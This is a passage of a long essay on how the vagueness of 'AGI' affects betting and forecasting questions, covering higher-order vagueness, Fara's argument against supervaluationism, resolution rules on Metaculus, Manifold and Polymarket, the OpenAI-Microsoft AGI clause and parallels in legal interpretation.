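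"The system" is itself vague, so the problem is wider than a choice between two harnesses. We could line up a series of set-ups, each giving Astra a little more help than the last. In the first, it keeps only its own notes. Later ones preserve its hidden reasoning, let it run code, and let it save the programs it writes. ARC Prize tried something similar, and Astra wrote a maze solver and then a separate program to deal with moving patrols. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Further along the series, people write the programs for Astra, and in the last set-up a person suggests each move. Astra is clearly not playing alone by then, but it's hard to say which set-up was the first in which it had help that counts.

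People making a bet can avoid these problems by naming the harness, the effort level, the tools allowed and the maximum cost. Astra would clearly have failed the criterion "at least 80% with ARC Prize's standard harness, at any effort level".

### "Definitely AGI" has borderline cases too

So far the row of systems has had exact edges at 41 and 71, which are no more believable than an exact edge at 56. An engineer who is sure that system 90 is clearly AGI may not know whether system 72 is clearly AGI or only borderline. If so, "clearly AGI" also has borderline cases, which is called higher-order vagueness.

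Philosophers describe it with an operator, D, for "definitely". DA(72) means that system 72 is definitely AGI. A system is borderline if neither DA nor D¬A holds of it. It is a borderline case of "definitely AGI" if neither DDA nor D¬DA holds, meaning that it is not definite whether the system is definitely AGI.

Suppose the unclear edges run from 35 to 46 and from 65 to 76. The old region had two edges, at 41 and 71. Now there are four, at 35, 47, 65 and 77, and nobody can say exactly where those are either. Adding a further unclear zone around each of the four makes eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any finite number of intermediate categories only delays the sharp line.

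### Fara's argument against gaps at every level

Supervaluationists say nobody can find a sharp line in the row of systems because a gap of borderline systems separates those that are definitely not AGI from those that definitely are. To explain why nobody can find the edge of "definitely AGI" either, they seem to need another gap there, and so on at each higher level. Delia Graff Fara argued in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) that they cannot consistently accept all of these gaps.

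Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out the argument for a row of men of decreasing height. It carries over to the AI systems, with one gap principle for each level:

- Level 1: if system *n* is definitely not AGI, then system *n* + 1 is not definitely AGI.
- Level 2: if system *n* is definitely not *definitely AGI*, then system *n* + 1 is not definitely *definitely AGI*.
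- Each higher level adds another "definitely" to the phrase in italics.

The argument also uses a rule called D-introduction, which allows anyone who has established a statement to infer that it is definitely true. Supervaluationists seem committed to this rule because they equate truth with truth on every admissible precisification. The steps are:

1. System 0 is not AGI.
2. By D-introduction, system 0 is definitely not AGI.
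3. By the level 1 gap, system 1 is not definitely AGI.
4. By D-introduction, system 1 is definitely not definitely AGI.
5. By the level 2 gap, system 2 is not definitely definitely AGI.
6. After a hundred gap principles, system 100 is not "definitely … definitely AGI", with a hundred "definitely"s.
7. But system 100 is AGI, and a hundred uses of D-introduction show that it *is* "definitely … definitely AGI", with a hundred "definitely"s.

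Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. The argument needs only a clear case at each end, the rule and the gaps, so it applies wherever the borderline region is. A supervaluationist who keeps the rule can accept gaps at the first few levels, but she has to reject the gap at some level up to the hundredth, and at that level she can no longer explain why nobody can find a sharp line.

Wright had already published an argument based on the same idea in *Is higher order vagueness coherent?* (1992). Cobreros notes that Wright's argument, unlike Fara's, includes steps that a supervaluationist would reject.

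### Replies to Fara

Cobreros gives up D-introduction. He argues that the rule depends on surveying all the precisifications from outside, which makes truth exact and rules out higher-order vagueness. In his alternative, the admissible precisifications depend on which one you start from.

For example, suppose that for each cutoff, all cutoffs up to 15 places away are admissible from it. Starting from 56, the admissible cutoffs run from 41 to 71. System 71 is AGI on all of them, so "system 71 is AGI" is true. But 57 is one of those cutoffs, and 72 is admissible from 57. System 71 falls short of 72, so "system 71 is *definitely* AGI" is not true. Step 2 of Fara's argument, and every later step of that kind, is therefore invalid. The arithmetic is the same as for the epistemicist's margins for error, but here the margin does not come from ignorance.

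In *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, Incurvati and Schlöder (2021) think this gives up too much, because the step from "A" to "definitely A" (D-introduction) is central to how "definitely" works. They add that Elia Zardini has derived a similar paradox without that step. They keep D-introduction and weaken the logic of "definitely" elsewhere. Normally, if A definitely implies B, then if A is definite, B is definite. Incurvati and Schlöder reject this as a general conditional, but they still allow someone who has asserted that A is definite and that A definitely implies B to infer that B is definite. They can accept the inference without the conditional because conditional proof fails in supervaluationism. Williamson counted that failure as an objection to supervaluationism, but Incurvati and Schlöder consider it an advantage.

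Keefe answers that "admissible" is vague in the language she uses to state her theory. To describe its vagueness she needs a further language, in which "admissible" is vague again, and so on. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* objects that paradoxes return when her theory is applied to the vagueness of vagueness.

Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues instead that there is nothing to explain, because higher-order vagueness is an illusion that comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. People rarely talk about borderline borderline cases, but they also rarely say "I know that I know that I know", even though that sentence makes sense. It is also easy to construct a sorites argument for "borderline", which is some evidence that the word is itself vague.

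The replies show that a supervaluationist can avoid contradiction if she gives something up, but none of them would help a judge find out whether system 72 is a clear case.

### New vague words in the criteria

When people say that the vagueness of "AGI" comes back in its definition, as they often do, they have usually noticed that the definition contains another vague word. This differs from higher-order vagueness, which concerns where the borderline cases of "AGI" begin. Manifold's *AGI When?*, for example, depends on a "high quality" Turing test, and traders argued about borderline cases of "high quality" when a study of such a test came out. One objected that the study's participants were "not exactly smart", and another thought the phrase meant AI experts as judges, people with doctorates as the human competitors, and hours for each interview.

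Writers can deal with such words one at a time. For example, the criteria for general AI require a system to pass its Turing test "reliably", but then allow a single demonstration to count. This may be a poor account of reliability, but it removes one possible dispute. Writers only need to remove the vague words that could make a likely outcome hard to judge. "Assemble" has borderline cases, but they don't matter if the robot can't pick up the parts.

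Higher-order vagueness enters the criteria when they contain words such as "clearly", "definitely" or "undisputed". A cautious-sounding rule that resolves a question "yes" only if a system is *clearly* AGI moves the argument from whether system 56 is AGI to whether system 72 is clearly AGI.

Some question writers avoid defining AGI by asking whether somebody will claim it. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was clearly "no". The same question about Astra would have been much harder to resolve, because Brockman spoke only for himself. The criteria would have needed to specify whose statements count as OpenAI's.

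A result can meet exactly worded criteria and still miss the point of the question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Telling the judge to follow the spirit of the question would prevent some of this, but the judge would then have to decide what the question's writer meant by AGI.

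### Ending the regress by decree

The four theories disagree about whether the levels of vagueness end. Epistemicists hold that every level has an exact line: there is a first system that is AGI, a first system that anyone can know is AGI, and so on. Our ignorance of where the lines fall recurs at every level, but epistemicism doesn't need it to end. This is an advantage of the theory, because rivals who reject an exact line for "AGI" often end up with one somewhere else.

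Degree theorists have a sharp line where "it is AGI" stops being wholly false, unless they follow Smith and leave "acceptable" vague. Supervaluationists have to accept a sharp line at some level or change their logic. Shapiro's version of supervaluationism has to deal with the same levels of vagueness. Contextualists can hold that what counts as a clear case also shifts with the conversation, but they still need an account of what happens within one conversation. On Raffman's later view, the regress of borderline cases may never start, because nobody is obliged to call any case borderline.

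People can write resolution criteria without first settling which theory of vagueness is correct. Suppose two people agree that a bet pays if a system completes at least 160 of 200 tasks. Their rule is an agreement about when to pay, while the theories try to describe where "AGI" applies. Even if "AGI" has a hidden boundary, the rule can't be wrong about where it lies, because the rule makes no claim about it. The rule settles who gets the money but leaves open whether the system is AGI.

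The instruction can still contain vague words, and so can any further instruction about how to read them. This regress stops when an instruction names a person to decide instead of giving another definition. If the rules make a judge's decision final, the bettors only have to find out what she decided. That could in theory be borderline too, for example if she speaks unclearly, but they can then ask her to repeat it.

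## Deciding a borderline case: yes, no, void, partial or a panel

The judge named in a bet may still face a hard case. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the best AI system at the end of 2027 is AGI, and that system is number 56 in the row of 101. The judge knows everything about it that tests can show. She can rule "yes" or "no", void the contract and return everyone's money, pay out part of the $100, or pass the case to a panel.

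### Which theory supports which ruling

| Ruling on system 56 | What the contract pays | Who could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| No | $0 | A supervaluationist, if the contract pays only when the claim is true |
| Yes | $100 | A supervaluationist, if the contract pays unless the claim is false |
| Void | The price the buyer paid | A supervaluationist, if the contract doesn't cover claims that are neither |
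| Partial | $52, or $50 as a round figure | A degree theorist, or an epistemicist who pays by the odds |
| Panel | $0 or $100 | A contextualist who thinks competent speakers may go either way |

An epistemicist believes that either "yes" or "no" is correct, so in her view a $52 payout can't be the right verdict. It can still be a fair way to divide money over a fact that nobody can know. People who say that AGI has arrived should have to show it, which is a reason to rule "no" whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

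Partial payment fits tolerance better because it can shrink the difference in payout between nearly identical systems. With a single cutoff, the two systems on either side of it differ by $100. If the judge pays $50 for every borderline system, there are two jumps of $50, at systems 41 and 71. If the payment rises in a straight line from $0 at system 40 to $100 at system 71, each step is worth only about $3, and hardly anyone would argue over whether the best system was number 56 or 57. But the judge then needs a scale for the whole borderline region, and for real systems that means choosing weights.

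### The rules of Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket

Metaculus has two labels for a question that it can't resolve. "Ambiguous" is for cases where reality is unclear, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. "Annulled" is for cases where the question itself is unclear, even though the facts are known. A missing test result would therefore make a question about AGI ambiguous, while a thoroughly tested system 56 would lead Metaculus to annul it. Metaculus scores neither, because if two careful forecasters read a question differently, one would get a bad score through no fault of their own. A yes-or-no question on the site can't resolve to a value between yes and no.

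Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council for its most important questions. This person or group has the authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria.

On Manifold, the person who created a question normally resolves it. The Manifold FAQ recommends a full "yes" or "no", but lets the creator choose a percentage if the outcome lies between them and there is a good reason. Only moderators and staff can void a question (resolve it "N/A"). Voiding undoes every trade, so someone who sold at a profit months earlier loses that profit and may end up with a negative balance. If the creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, the Manifold moderators' guide says to void the question unless three out of three moderators agree that one reading is favoured strongly enough. This resembles the supervaluationist's rule that a claim is true only if it is true under every acceptable definition.

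Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, uses a longer procedure. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else can challenge it within two hours by posting the same amount. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that too, holders of a crypto token called UMA debate the case for a day or two and then vote. According to Polymarket, a disputed market takes four to six days to settle. The company can publish clarifications after trading has begun, but these can't change the question's basic intent.

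The voters choose among "no", "yes", "unknown" and "too early". UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide to checking proposals, gives the first three the values 0, 1 and 0.5, so "unknown" normally splits the money equally. Its example of an unresolvable question is whether the weather was nice on a certain day, which is plainly vague. But Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* says a 50-50 result is only for a real lack of objective, verifiable information, not for unclear wording or compromise. The two guides seem to give different advice about system 56. Polymarket Guide's *Evolving Use of P4* says that in the past, lasting ambiguity usually led to "no" and less often to 50-50. It also describes a dispute that voters left open after the deadline because it was still unclear.

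Polymarket sometimes refunds the losing side when it thinks a vote went against its stated criteria. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* explains that the vote remains final, so the winners keep their money too. A subvaluationist might support this, since they can find for both sides in a borderline case, but few bookmakers could afford to do it often.

### The best forecast under each rule

The rule for borderline cases affects forecasts made long before anyone applies it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will clearly have arrived by the deadline, a 40% chance that the best system will be borderline, and a 40% chance that AGI clearly won't have arrived. If borderline counts as "no", she should forecast 20%. If it counts as "yes", she should forecast 20% + 40% = 60%.

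The other two rules require a little algebra. Under the quadratic score, a forecast *p* for an outcome *x* receives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The forecaster aims to minimize the average penalty.

If a borderline outcome voids the question, it adds no penalty. Her expected penalty is

0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*² = 0.6(*p* − 1/3)² + 0.133.

The squared term can't be negative, so the penalty is lowest when *p* is 1/3. This is the chance of a clear "yes" given that the outcome is clear, or 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4).

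If a borderline outcome resolves at one half, her expected penalty is

0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.4(½ − *p*)² + 0.4*p*² = (*p* − 0.4)² + 0.14.

The expected penalty is lowest at 40%, which is also the expected value of the outcome (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4). For any set of possible outcomes with expected value *m*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *m*)² plus the variance of the outcome. The forecaster can't affect the variance, so her best forecast is always *m*. If borderline cases resolved at 0.52 instead of ½, her best forecast would be 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 41%.

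If the score instead penalized the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, her best forecast would be the median outcome, which here is 50%.

A second forecaster gives 1% to a clear "yes", 97% to a borderline outcome and 2% to a clear "no".

| What happens to a borderline outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as no | 20% | 1% |
| Counts as yes | 60% | 98% |
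| Voids the question | 33% | 33% |
| Resolves at one half | 40% | 49.5% |

When borderline outcomes void the question, two forecasters can give the same forecast even if they disagree widely about how likely a borderline outcome is. If borderline outcomes count as half instead, a forecast of 50% could come from someone who is certain the outcome will be borderline or from someone who is certain it won't be and thinks yes and no are equally likely. A question writer who wants to know how likely a borderline outcome is should ask about that separately.

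The same numbers are fair prices in a market. With voiding, someone who buys a $1 "yes" share at price *q* has a 0.2 chance of gaining 1 − *q* and a 0.4 chance of losing *q*, so she breaks even on average when *q* is 1/3. With a half payment, the share is worth 40 cents on average.

A forecaster often doesn't know how the judge will rule. If the first forecaster thinks the judge is equally likely to rule a borderline case "yes", "no" or void, the overall chance of a "yes" is 1/3 and the overall chance of a scored result is 13/15. She should forecast the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a scored result, or about 38%.

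### Voiding as a way to avoid losing

Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that voiding a market can harm a lot of people, though people often suggest it because it seems to harm nobody. In its example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on "yes". If aliens arrive, he collects his winnings. If they don't, he points out that he never specified extraterrestrial aliens and proposes that the fairest thing is to refund everyone, including himself.

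Markets on AGI are more exposed to selective voiding than markets on aliens, because doubts about their wording are usually real. If a creator resolves "yes" when AGI clearly arrives and finds a reason to void the question otherwise, the right forecast is 100%, however unlikely AGI is. Similarly, a trader who notices an ambiguity can bet on the less likely side without asking about it, then demand a refund if the ruling goes against him.

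The essay's rule of thumb is that voiding may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely under each answer. Borderline AGI fails this test in one respect, because progress passes through the borderline region on the way to a clear "yes". A bettor on "no" who sees the best system reach number 65 has good reason to want the question voided before it reaches 71. The essay generally recommends resolving an unclear outcome to a percentage, such as "this counts as 75% YES", with exceptions, such as when the criteria specified in advance what would void the question.

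A commenter on Manifold distinguishes voiding a question from not knowing its answer. If a question depends on its creator's opinion and the creator disappears, the commenter says the true answer is "we don't know" and would resolve the question at the probability that the creator would have said "yes". That is reasonable when an opinion is missing, but a borderline case has no unknown answer to estimate unless epistemicists are right that the vague term has a hidden boundary.

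### Bets that ended in dispute

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* uses the bet to show how ordinary words can prove imprecise. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling, or as doing so regularly. The essay reports that an arbiter settled the matter and made the question more exact. The arbiter mainly had to decide what the bet's words covered, rather than learn more about the restaurants.

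Waiting sometimes settles a borderline case. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes. Three months later he announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures didn't get the details right, and he agreed to wait for the deadline. In 2025 he claimed victory again with pictures from a much better model. Neither side needed a theory of what "correctly" meant, because the bet had almost three years left when the unclear case came up. Waiting would not help with a borderline case on the last day.

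Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* had a rule for an unclear ending. If no AI system had beaten the community by 2026, and no negative result had appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the question would resolve to the creator's own credence that an existing system could have done it after four months of one engineer's work. Traders, who priced it at 47% at one point, were therefore forecasting both AI and the creator's opinion of it. That credence is closer to an epistemicist's odds than to a degree of truth, because it mostly concerns a missing fact about what would happen if an engineer tried. The creator promised not to bet, which was important because their opinion could set the payout.

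Polymarket's best-known dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had worn a suit. The market opened on 22 May 2025 and asked whether he would wear one before July. He then came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account described him as "in a suit last night". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market went to "yes" on 1 July but ended at "no" after somebody disputed it.

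Everyone could look at the photographs, so no ordinary facts were missing, yet the vote wasn't close. In the final round "no" received 93.25%, "yes" 5.44% and 50-50 only 0.02%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, which puts the total volume at $242 million. People with more tokens have more votes, so the 93% doesn't measure the share of English speakers who would deny that the outfit was a suit.

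Past rulings also had a strong influence. In May the token holders had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Precedence* explains that token holders usually let precedent override all other evidence except Polymarket's own clarifications. Precedent makes rulings easier to predict, and traders seem to have predicted this one, since "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final period. But precedent does not make the first ruling right. One bettor complained unsuccessfully that many reputable outlets had called the outfit a suit.

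Critics also suspect large token holders of voting for their own bets. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told Tim Craig of DL News that voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules because the system's long-term health depends on it. This is hard to take on trust because voting power is concentrated. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran was disputed because the two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power.

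### "AGI was announced" and "AGI exists"

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029, and traders gave that a 44% chance. The rule depends on a company's statement rather than on the system the title is about, so either could come true without the other. A company might announce AGI to impress investors when its best system is number 50, or keep quiet about number 90 if an announcement would bring regulation.

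A trader on that market needs to forecast both whether OpenAI will have AGI and whether it will announce it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by the deadline, an 80% chance that it would announce AGI if it had it, and a 20% chance that it would announce AGI if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, which is higher than the chance of AGI. If OpenAI were less inclined to claim AGI, the chance of an announcement could easily be lower than the chance of AGI.

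The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures wouldn't conflict even if the dates matched, because the first is about an announcement and the second is about AGI itself.

The Metaculus checklist for approving questions discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. People under pressure tend to choose vague or softened wording, which leads to a polarised argument about whether they said the words. Greg Brockman's remarks about GPT-6 Astra fit this description well. Under the checklist, a question also concerns the true answer rather than what a named source reports, unless its author stresses otherwise. A false announcement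 would therefore not settle a question about whether AGI exists.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test for AGI in their agreement several times before dropping the clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows these changes through public statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI's Charter publicly defined AGI in terms of "highly autonomous systems" and "most economically valuable work". The companies had therefore agreed what would happen when AGI arrived, but it would have been very hard to tell from the Charter when it had.

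In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The sum is fairly exact, but the test is still vague because OpenAI would not have to earn the money. Instead of judging a system's intelligence, somebody would have to forecast how much it could earn, over how many years and against which competitors. A system might be able to earn $100 billion for a company with no rivals but only $10 billion for a company with five.

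OpenAI (2025) announced the next version on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
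- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

The announcement also kept Microsoft's exclusive rights in place "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", without mentioning the panel in that sentence.

This version specified who had to agree, but it did not publicly specify who would sit on the panel, how large a majority they would need, or what standard they would apply. A joint statement in February 2026 referred to an unchanged "contractual definition of AGI", so the panel presumably had a definition to work from. Because the panel would meet only after OpenAI declared AGI, it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI had AGI and didn't say so. That may not have worried Microsoft much, because a declaration would mostly have cost it money. The fixed dates also limited what either side could gain from a dispute.

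OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force. The Verge reached the same conclusion, and Brockman later confirmed it.

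| Version | What it fixed | What it left vague |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | What Microsoft would lose once AGI existed | Most of the Charter's definition |
| 2023, as reported | A sum of about $100 billion | What a system has the "ability" to earn |
| October 2025 | An outside panel, and dates that limited its effect | The panel's members and standard |
| April 2026 | End dates and a cap on payments | Nothing that depends on AGI |

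Replacing a vague word with a date avoids the dispute, but the outcome no longer depends on what the word described. OpenAI will owe the payments through 2030, up to the cap, whether its best system by then is number 20 or number 90. The two companies evidently preferred this to having a panel rule on a borderline case such as number 56.

### Does a panel discover, report or decide?

OpenAI's word "verified" suggests that the panel would have discovered whether a system was AGI. It could have done so in a clear case. If OpenAI had declared AGI on the strength of system 20, experts could have tested the system and found the claim false. More tests would not settle whether system 56 was AGI. An epistemicist would say that it either was or wasn't, but that the experts could only guess which. According to the other three theories, there is no such fact for them to discover.

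A panel could report whether most informed people would call the system AGI, which is a factual question that a survey could check. Or the panel could choose one acceptable boundary for the purposes of the contract.

One way to tell whether a panel is discovering a fact, reporting usage or making a decision is to ask what would show that it was wrong. A new test result should overturn a discovery, and a better survey should overturn a report of usage. A decision can be unfair, biased or outside the panel's powers, but if it falls within the borderline region, no test or survey will show that it is incorrect. Polymarket's token holders seem inconsistent about this. Their guide says that voters should overturn a precedent if the earlier ruling was incorrect, yet voters usually let precedent override the evidence that might show this.

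The creator of a Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 both judged the market and bet in it. He would resolve it "yes" only if he believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He told traders that he more or less expected a system to qualify, but was betting on "no" because he doubted the experts would recognise it. He was therefore prepared to rule against his own opinion about AGI and profit from doing so. His position was consistent, because the market also required expert agreement, but it shows why judges should not be allowed to bet on markets they resolve.

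How much freedom a panel should have depends on whom people trust. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares accounting with law. People who can't trust accountants' judgement give them detailed rules, which means trusting whoever writes the rules. Legislators who trust judges, by contrast, can leave laws ambiguous for them to interpret. People betting on AGI face the same choice. They can give the panel a loose standard if they expect it to be more impartial than the question's writer. If its members are likely to own shares in AI companies, a list of 200 tasks is safer.

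Whatever standard it uses, a panel can make its verdict more useful by saying whether it thought the case was clear. "Yes, clearly" and "yes, by our decision" settle a bet the same way, but an outsider learns much about the system only from the first. A panel that votes on several connected questions also has to check that its answers are consistent, since majority answers to different questions can contradict one another.

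### Resolving a question by the share of experts who agree

A forecasting panel can publish how its members divide instead of giving a single verdict. The LEAP panel has asked its members to predict what share of the panel will later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to 2030. "Rapid" is vague, but the share will be an exact number, and it will be correct even if the case is borderline, because it only measures what the panel thinks.

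A forecast of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" is easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a future so dramatic that 90% of the panel would call it rapid, and a 75% chance to a slower one that only 20% would. Under the quadratic score she should forecast the expected share, 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%. This is neither her probability of rapid progress nor the share she expects in either future. If the score penalised the absolute error instead of its square, she should answer 20%, the median, and a reader might think she had ruled out the dramatic future.

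The same method would work for AGI. A question could resolve to the share of a named panel that calls the best system AGI on a given date, so a borderline system would produce a partial resolution without anyone declaring it borderline. But 60% agreement could mean that 60% of the panel think the system is clearly AGI and the rest think it clearly isn't, because they use different definitions. It could also mean that nearly everyone hesitated and slightly more of them voted yes. Asking each member for a definition, and separately whether the case is clear, would distinguish the two. The share also depends on who is on the panel when it votes, so the organisers need to say in advance how they will replace members who leave. Otherwise the result could move from 45% to 60% over four years without any member changing their mind.

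## Whether the choice of theory changes any decision

There is a good case that a panel ruling on system 56 doesn't need to choose a theory of vagueness first. On all four theories, the clear cases are the same, the sorites argument fails, and people can adopt a cutoff for a contract. None of the theories provides a usable place to draw the line in the borderline region.

### The same argument in law

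Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether the choice of theory changes any decision, because judges often have to apply vague words and can't decline to rule. Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher who has his own theory of vagueness, accepted an invitation to a symposium on vagueness and law hoping that his theory would help. In *A Little Help from Your Friends?* (2001), he concluded that philosophical theories of vagueness have nothing to offer legal theorists, even if the theories are true, and that legal theorists need only a reminder of some platitudes about vagueness.

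*The relevance of philosophical theories of vagueness to legal interpretation* (Weber 2019) defends the same view by going through the theories in turn. Weber borrows an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A law bans playing music in public so loudly that it seriously distresses the neighbours. A million people hold raves, each imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The first clearly breaks the law and the last clearly doesn't. If a judge has to convict or acquit every organiser, she will convict one and acquit another whose music was almost exactly as loud, although courts are supposed to treat like cases alike.

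If epistemicism is true, there is a correct place for the judge to stop convicting, but she can't know where it is, so she has to stop where it seems most appropriate. If supervaluationism or a degree theory is true, some organisers are neither clearly guilty nor clearly innocent, but she still has only two verdicts and again has to choose the more appropriate one. A contextualist can at least say that the context shifted between two neighbouring organisers, which gives her an excuse for treating them differently, but can't tell her where to let it shift. Weber concludes that the theories explain how people use vague words, whereas the judge wants to know what to do.

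That seems right about where to draw the line, but it is less clear that the judge should have only two verdicts. Weber mentions the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who thinks vagueness is a reason to make the law less all-or-nothing. For example, a fine that rose smoothly with the volume would be almost the same for organisers whose volumes differed only slightly. Weber replies that this argument relies only on general features of vagueness, which every theory has to accept.

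Schiffer later allowed that philosophy might help a little. He argued that a vague word's borderline cases can change from one use to the next, and that nobody knows exactly which cases those are. This is a problem for textualists, who think judges should look only to what a law's text meant when legislators wrote it. Weber replies that judges can see that the text often doesn't settle a case, whether or not they accept Schiffer's explanation.

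### Does a judge apply the law or make it?

Endicott thinks theories of vagueness matter more than this. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000) he argues that vagueness leaves the law indeterminate in many cases, so judges sometimes have to resolve disputes that the law does not resolve. He accepts that vagueness would not make the law indeterminate if epistemicism were true, since there would then always be a right answer to whether a vague law applies.

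Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that even if "serious distress" has an exact boundary, a legal system could let judges decide either way when nobody can know which side a case falls on. A contextualist could instead hold that ordinary speakers leave "serious distress" open but courts have to proceed as if the legislators had fixed its boundary. So a judge's freedom depends on the rules for judges. Likewise, the freedom of a panel ruling on AGI depends on its contract.

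Silk makes a similar point about public trust. People may lose confidence in courts that seem to decide borderline cases arbitrarily, but the decisions will look the same to them whether the law had an answer that nobody could know or had no answer at all.

Roy Sorensen, an epistemicist, argued in 2001 that judges are insincere, and in effect lie, when they rule on borderline cases. The abstract of a talk on this theme at the University of Pennsylvania gives a hypothetical example in which $3 million was a borderline case of "excessive bail" for Michael Jackson in 2004. Nobody could then know whether it was excessive. People should assert only what they know, so most of us could decline to answer, but a judge has to rule.

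The accusation works only if a ruling is an assertion. A judge who rules as if she had discovered that the bail is excessive claims knowledge she lacks. She makes no such claim if she says that the law is unclear on the matter and that she is setting the limit below $3 million. She can say this whichever theory of vagueness she holds, if her legal system allows it.

The philosopher Scott Soames claimed in 2012 that legal practice counts against epistemicism. Legislators often use vague words to leave hard cases to the courts. Suppose two towns ban vehicles from their parks, one to reduce pollution and the other to prevent collisions. A court should probably allow skateboards in the first park and ban them in the second. Soames thinks an epistemicist couldn't justify this, because she would first have to ask whether a skateboard is probably a vehicle, and the answer would be the same in both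 parks.

Weber objects that we cannot tell which side of a hidden boundary a borderline case is probably on. Silk adds that the legislators' purpose is part of how they used the word, so it may help determine where the boundary lies. If either is right, epistemicists can leave hard cases to later judgement like everyone else.

### What the theories say about system 56

The theories still describe a dispute differently, and some of the differences seem practical. Suppose two engineers who know all the facts have bet on whether system 56 is AGI.

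| Question | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theories | Contextualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must one of them be mistaken? | Yes | Neither has said anything false | Each is about half right | Not if they use different standards |
| Does the judge find the answer or make it? | She guesses at an answer that exists | She makes it | She can find a degree but has to make a yes or no | She makes it by fixing a standard |
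| Could more research help? | Probably not | No | Only in choosing a scale | Only in learning what the engineers meant |
| Should she return the stakes? | Not because of vagueness alone, since someone has won | Yes, if the contract doesn't cover the case | She could divide them instead | Yes, if they meant different things |
| Can anyone blame a person who acts on one answer? | Yes, for taking a reckless risk | Not without taking sides | Yes, if another act was more clearly right | Only by a standard that applied to the act |

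Several of these differences don't affect what the engineers should do. An epistemicist and a supervaluationist would both tell them to stop insisting on their answers, the first because neither engineer knows and the second because neither answer is true. No theory gives a reason to run another round of tests on system 56. The theories do differ about the stakes, but the engineers can write a rule for borderline cases into the bet.

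Blame is harder to settle by contract. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) considers someone at a party who made a borderline promise to vote for Mary. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk. He now thinks Fred has much better policies. If epistemicism is true, he is in much the same position as someone who can't remember whether he promised, and he should weigh the chance that he did. A degree theorist would tell him to choose whichever vote is permissible to the highest degree.

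Williams prefers a third answer, based on a form of supervaluationism. The voter has to decide whether those words counted as a promise, vote accordingly, and treat similar words the same way in future. Nobody who stays neutral on whether he promised can then blame him. A critic who says he wronged Mary by voting for Fred has to claim that he did promise, and the facts leave that open.

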